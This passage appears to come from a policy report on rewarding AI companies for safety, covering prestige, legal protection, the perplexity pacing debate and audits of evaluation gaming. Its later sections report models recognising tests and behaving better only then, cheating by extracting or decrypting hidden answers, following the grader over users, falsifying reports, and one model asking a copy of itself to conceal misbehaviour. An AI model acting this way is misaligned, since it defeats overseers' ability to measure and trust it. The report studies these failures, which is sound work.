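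Arbel's last proposed reward is prestige, through a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public safety leaderboard. This is the proposal closest to a relative reward, and Arbel claims that companies can't easily game it because they can't consistently fake the achievements needed to top a leaderboard. But some American law schools competing for prestige manipulated their admissions and employment figures, and AI companies have found ways to raise test scores without building better models.

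The evidence that prestige rewards improve safety is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites a US government programme that gives safe workplaces a flag to fly. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but workplaces with few injuries are the most likely to apply, so the gap may partly reflect which workplaces join. Injury counts are also easy to suppress, as the inquiry into Southern California Edison's safety bonuses showed.

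Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes recruitment as a reward for safety that needs no government. He asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Anthropic also benefits from Amodei's account. Still, the reward is relative, since a practice attracts recruits only while competitors lack it.

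### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection as the reward. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would set safety standards and carry out yearly audits of the AI companies that chose to join it. If a customer misused a certified company's model to hurt someone, the victim could not sue the company in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. A company would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI companies to telephone companies, which victims can't sue for fraud committed over the phone.

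Companies would be tempted to join the most lenient body. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection of every company it had certified. Each company would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. The threat resembles the vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model of auditors, and it also works only if the government notices what the certifier missed. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument. If one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might not dare to revoke its licence.

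Ball also expects the private bodies to need staff from the AI industry, who may own shares in the companies they audit. The proposed remedies include making these staff sell their shares and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience.

Legal protection is worth most to the companies whose customers are most likely to cause harm. If a successful claim would cost $5 billion, the protection is worth an average of $200 million a year to a company with a 4% yearly chance of facing one, and $50 million to a company with a 1% chance. This usefully gives the riskiest companies the strongest reason to seek certification, but the reward gives them no further reason to become safer once they are certified.

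Victims would lose claims they might otherwise have won. Ball suggests the government could limit the protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of damage, which would preserve the threat of a lawsuit over the worst harms. The protection may not cover some of the claims that worry companies now. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and these may fall outside the protection because a user who harms only himself is not a clear case of misuse against others.

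### Few companies, new models and rare disasters

Nine companies is a small group for a relative reward. Medicare compares thousands of hospitals, and Ofwat, which had far fewer water companies to compare, objected to losing even one. In Wales, where it had only two, Ofwat used absolute targets. AI companies also differ in ways that affect their scores. Mistral, which came last on the Index, told the news agency AFP that the Index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, and a company often can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded.

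A regulator could adjust for open release, as Shleifer proposed doing for hilly terrain. However, a water company can't change its terrain, whereas Mistral chooses whether to release its models openly. An adjustment would reward companies for giving up control of their models, but refusing to make one would discourage open release even where its benefits outweigh its risks.

A score can also be out of date by the time the reward is paid. Some of the results behind Medicare's 2027 hospital payments date from July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stelling and colleagues scored a policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 and replaced nine months later, in February 2026. A bonus paid on that score after the change would have rewarded a policy no longer in force. One of the Index's experts criticised the new version for weakening the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally.

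Ball notes that companies update their models almost weekly, and argues that regulators should therefore oversee the company rather than the model. But a company's models can differ widely. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan began publishing results on 17 safety benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, cheated in 62.8% of tests of whether a model exploits loopholes to score well. If a regulator scored only Google's best model, Google could keep selling the other one without losing points. Weighting each model's score by how much the model is used would help, much as CMS weights scores by membership when insurers merge contracts.

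Gray Swan's approach has a clear advantage over the two scorecards because it tests what models do instead of reading what companies promise, but it still can't observe the harms that matter most. Suppose one company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 0.5% chance. After ten years, there is a 78% chance that neither has caused one, so their records would be identical even though the first company is four times as dangerous. A water regulator can check a service score against burst pipes and floods every year, but an AI regulator might have nothing to check its safety score against until it was too late to correct the score's weights.

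### Antitrust law and shared metrics

American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Ball warns that AI companies could break it by sharing safety information directly, and that the government or a private body would have to act as an intermediary. Amodei has said companies would need a narrow government waiver before they could discuss slowing development together. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The September 2026 accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, and the centre thinks it might work as a waiver in practice.

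Having an outside body score each company from separate reports would raise fewer legal problems than having the companies design a metric together. Keeping some restrictions also makes economic sense, because relative rewards are open to collusion, and five or six companies that meet regularly can collude more easily than the larger group of water companies. A waiver would do least damage if it let companies discuss how to measure safety but not how much to spend on it.

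### Standards that slide with competitors

AI companies could lower their safety standards together without a secret agreement, because some have published the conditions under which they would lower theirs in response to a competitor. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to what competitors offered. Anthropic's policy at the time said it might lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because the extra risk from its own model would be small. OpenAI's policy allowed the same only if the company told the public, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and kept its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

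The reasoning is plausible in a narrow case. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, stronger safeguards at another may achieve little. Williams and colleagues answer that a company would have to know how capable its competitor's model was, how good its safeguards were, and whether the total risk would stay the same, and it can't easily establish any of these from outside. The terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may gain more from two models together than from either alone. Some risks also grow with every careless company. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

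Standards could fall suddenly, if one company's cut leads all the others to cut theirs, or slowly, through a series of cuts that each look small. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors did.

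A relative reward would not stop such a slide. Suppose three companies score 80, 70 and 60 for their safeguards, and the weakest cuts its score to 40. The other two then cut theirs to 60 and 50. Both still have stronger safeguards than the company that started it, and under the median rule all three receive the same reward as before. In a larger group, the rule would penalise a company that cut its safeguards alone, which gives some protection against the first cut, but the penalty would disappear once enough others did the same.

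Williams and colleagues note that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths. A fixed minimum would solve the problem for AI companies too, if a regulator could define it. The 65 criteria are one possible starting point. They come from industries outside AI, so AI companies can't lower the standard by lowering their own. Ofwat sought the same protection when it began comparing water companies with the rest of the economy.

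### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that all the leading companies could share. It shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives a 40% probability to the piece of text that actually comes next has a perplexity of 2.5, and one that always gives 50% has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and lower is better for both. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

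Perplexity measures a model's capability, not its safety, so a model with low perplexity may be carefully controlled while one with high perplexity may give careless medical advice. A limit on perplexity sets the point at which a company must pass a safety test before it builds anything more capable, but the limit can't replace the test.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's, but found three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI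 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, and Pachocki had already said that ignoring later training was a weakness. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this weakness using open-weight models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed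 of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into later training, which the cap would not cover.

Kaplan's second objection is gaming. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, a company under a limit wants its figure to look worse, and could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game it. They say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do most jobs well despite predicting ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and that a limit would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing development.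 Neither they nor Kaplan reports that a company has gamed the figure, but no company has yet been under a limit that would give it a reason to.

Even honestly reported figures might not be comparable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data, and that both affect the result. An outside body could remove some of these differences by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per letter.

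The third objection is the multitask problem. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would move their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks for reinforcement learning and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. Of these measures, only the ability to evade monitoring is close to a safety metric.

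Kaplan also published a more direct measure, Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour, in which lower is better. The score falls as the company's models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger models really behave better, a limit on pretraining could make the industry less safe. But Kaplan cautions that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

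## Experiments and audits on gaming in AI evaluation

Kaplan's caution is about gaming by the AI model itself, which can happen without anyone at the company intending it and has no close parallel among water companies or hospitals. Companies can also game AI tests in more familiar ways, by choosing which results to publish or by training models on the test questions. The difference matters because the threat of a fine for misreporting does not deter a company that honestly reports an inflated score.

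Nobody has studied either kind of gaming while a regulator was paying for a safety score. The companies studied wanted publicity and customers, and most of the evidence comes from tests of their models' capabilities rather than their safety. The studies show that gaming happens and how far it can move a score, but they can't show how much a payment would increase gaming.

### Private tests on a public ranking

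Chatbot Arena is a website that has ranked AI models since 2023 using its visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The researchers found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see how each scored, and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories.

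Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually the luckiest. The researchers showed this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a typical error of about 11. With errors of that size, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. The best of 10 identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points.

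LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. Singh, Nan and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but they gave about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena has the better argument about the part of the gain that comes from luck.

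New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from a real difference between versions. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which the company had considered good enough to release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them, and that gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. The better-scoring version probably did suit Arena's voters better, so its advantage would last. LMArena regards this as a benefit because a good ranking should help companies find their best models, but that is true only if voters' tastes match what the model's customers need.

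After the 27 private tests, one version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place in the ranking. LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a special version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

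The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the ranking, published a policy in March 2024 that allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. LMArena cited this policy to rebut the claim of an "unstated policy", but also promised to state explicitly in future that companies may test several versions at once. Companies that had read the policy would have known that they could test a model privately, but perhaps not that they could test 27 models.

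Companies also receive the questions that Arena's visitors put to their models, and can train on them. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. To see how much this could help, they trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but with different shares from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in Arena's style, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

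This is the best controlled evidence of a score rising faster than general quality, though the score comes from ArenaHard, not the Arena ranking itself. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers. The researchers reply that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation between two tests can break down once companies train for one of them, as Goodhart's law predicts, so Arena's voters might have been harder to please than the automatic judge.

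### A coding test that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults from 12 public code projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each problem. It became a standard measure of progress. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI recommended abandoning the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

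OpenAI had found two faults. The first was that the automatic tests rejected correct answers. Its engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for fixes to separate bugs. The flawed problems made up about 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models had little room to show improvement.

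The second fault was that some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the code projects are public and companies train their models on public code. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three reproduced parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions, and Google's did so from little more than a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge, which could account for up to six points of its score.

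OpenAI reported these faults in its own test and model, which makes the finding more credible. The research group Epoch AI has also marked the test "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*, though it had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems contained errors.

A company could gain from either fault without cheating. Its score could rise because its training data included more of the 12 projects, much as US hospitals' readmission figures improved when the claim form grew longer. If every company's models had seen the same number of answers, a relative reward would cancel out the effect. OpenAI didn't report how much each model had seen, so nobody can tell whether exposure changed the companies' ranking.

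### Safety scores and general capability

A safety test can also reward a company for making its models more capable, which it was doing anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' safety test scores with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both capability and the amount of computing used in training.

Later results don't all follow that pattern. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploited loopholes in a task instead of doing it as intended. Models that reasoned for longer exploited loopholes slightly more often, so extra capability can lower a safety score on tests of this kind. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models.

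A regulator could predict each company's safety score from its model's capability and pay only for any amount above the prediction, much as Shleifer proposed adjusting for terrain. This would be unfair if greater capability made models safer, for example because they misunderstood fewer instructions. But it would stop a company from collecting a safety bonus for capability gains it had already planned. With only about nine companies, the regulator would have to estimate the relationship between capability and safety scores from many models per company.

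The adjustment would also miss the problem that Kaplan raised, since a higher score might mean only that the model had recognised the test.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, they asked the model up to five questions about whether it looked like a test, and averaged the answers.

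The score is the chance that a model gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three leading American companies the newest model did best. An earlier study by Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as using software tools.

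These figures are sensitive to the method. Questions that revealed one model's ability well could do little better than chance with another, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. The source of the real-use examples also mattered. All the models rated conversations with Anthropic's models as more like real use, and the identity of the model that had taken part explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. A company could therefore look better or worse depending on which examples a tester happened to collect.

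The study measures what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple statistical classifier could use it to separate test prompts from real ones. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it.

Even imperfect recognition of tests could reverse a ranking. Suppose model X misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 2.8% of tests and 8.2% of real conversations. Model Y does not distinguish between the two and misbehaves in 5% of both. A relative reward would pay X's company more, although Y is safer in use.

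### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The example assumes that X behaves better when it detects a test, and experimental results differ on how often that happens. The most direct evidence comes from telling models that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. But few models had shown clear signs of suspecting a test without the note, so the original measurement may have been fairly accurate. The note may also have worked as an instruction to be careful.

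Other researchers have altered the models' reasoning or internal activity. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that raising or lowering the internal signal of test awareness changed behaviour on safety tests, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Bronson Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly.

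Studies that only observe models give a less consistent picture. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention a test more often tend to behave more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found such remarks make little difference to what reasoning models do. Both findings could be right, because Aranguri and Bloom compared different models, and a company that trains its models to behave well may also produce models that talk about tests. The experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence of cause, but they put models into states that may not arise naturally.

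A regulator can't rely on a model's written reasoning to settle the question. Another study cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Deckenbach and colleagues, suggests that models that learned about tests during training may score as safer without mentioning a test. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

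### Cheating during a test

Some models raise their scores by breaking a test's rules. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested it on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cases.

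| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. If a regulator based a company's reward on such a score, the reward would depend on a rule for counting cheating attempts, and no engineering standard can supply that rule. The obvious rule, counting them as failures, works only for the cheating that testers detect. It also makes a capable model look weaker, which would benefit a company subject to a capability limit of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic have debated.

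METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. A company whose model cheats less under one tester's instructions might therefore lose its advantage under another's.

### Models that follow the grader

A model can also behave well because reinforcement learning has taught it to seek high scores from an automatic grader. As long as the grader rewards helpful work, this model looks the same as one that aims to help the user.

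*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred another. The second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its own grader preferred, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

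The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might recognise that as a test and choose the answer it expects the testers to approve of. Some of OpenAI's models did this in the researchers' trials. The grader's preference also had to conflict with another party's, because in early trials models that learned only what the grader liked assumed that users liked it too.

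To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please. Its main failure was with the model trained to please users, which appeared to favor the grader slightly on three of the four sets of coding tasks.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On coding style, the later versions followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. The models' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

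Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

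The late version looks very honest when a grader, such as a safety test, rewards honesty. Its score on such a test would be little evidence of what the model does when it expects a reward for something else. A similar gap widened in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research had trained independently and that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

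The evidence that training causes this comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, using versions that OpenAI never released. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so a model that showed no sign of following the grader might not have absorbed the beliefs.

The result still matters for a payment scheme, because a company that earned money from a safety score would have a reason to train its models on similar tests. That training might make a model safer or teach it to recognise what the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the second outcome will become more common as models improve, but nobody has tested this with a payment at stake.

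### Hidden and renewed questions

Keeping test questions out of training data reduces contamination. OpenAI ran its memory check on a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. OpenAI also uses tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, which it describes as resource-intensive.

In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, so checking about a quarter of the test took more than 800 reviews. Three reviewers per problem had not been enough when the test was built. A regulator that replaced its questions every year would have to pay for similar work each time.

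Keeping answers secret does not work if the model can reach them during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the answers in METR's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix. Neither of these simple precautions would help with answers that a model memorised in training.

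A company can fit its model to the style of a test even when the questions keep changing. Arena's visitors write new questions every day, and Meta could still enter a version designed to please them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on such a ranking. A private test can have the same weakness, and outsiders are less able to notice it.

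### Outside testers

METR detected cheating that would have multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than twentyfold, the clearest success for an outside tester among these cases. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and says the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

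*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside tester declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A payment scheme would need a rule for such cases. Southern Water's missing samples show the risk of counting a missing result as a pass, but counting it as a failure would penalise a company merely because its model can recognise tests.

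Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) than the models it used for comparison. But the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or recognised them without saying so. Forkast reports that in about 70% of one group of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misjudged what the testers were measuring and tried to game the test with strategies that didn't work.

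Two independent testers could also give the same model quite different scores without either making a mistake. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its tools and raised its limits on how much text a model could process. Models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, and Epoch AI had to test the main models again. A relative reward would need the same tester, or the same set of tools, for every company.

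### Publishing every run

Singh, Nan and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version a company enters, with no right to withdraw one, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its operators have said they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison criticised this response for not addressing the main complaint, since companies could still discard their lower scores without publishing them.

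Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately, but it adds other protections. A score from private testing stays provisional until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that gets a score before release must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena doesn't stop testing a public model once it has started, so a company can't withdraw the model after poor early results.

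These rules address luck and the kind of substitution Meta used, and they place little burden on companies. They still let a company choose the version that voters like best. Publishing every run would expose that choice, but companies would lose a private way to compare unfinished models, and some might test less. A regulator could allow private testing but base rewards only on a separate test that each company takes once, after release, though none of these studies tried this.

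### Incident reports and access for auditors

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that finds and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

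A count of reported incidents is therefore a poor basis for payment. Suppose one company has 50 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 100 and detects 30%. The first reports 40 and the second 30, so a relative reward would favour the company with twice as many incidents and much weaker monitoring. Southern California Edison's injury bonuses similarly discouraged reporting. A regulator could instead pay for how well a company detects incidents that auditors have planted, though none of these studies tested it.

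Auditors also need access to more than a released model. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. It still concluded that ordinary pre-release testing can't establish whether training has made a model better at evading the monitoring system, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Højmark and colleagues had that kind of access to o3 and saw its tendency to follow the grader grow during training, which a test of the finished model would not have shown.

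The access was expensive to use. The coding-style experiments alone needed 36 separately trained copies of each of four versions of o3, or 144 in all. The access also required OpenAI's cooperation, since its staff carried out most of the training. A company might be less willing to share unfinished models if its payment depended on the results.
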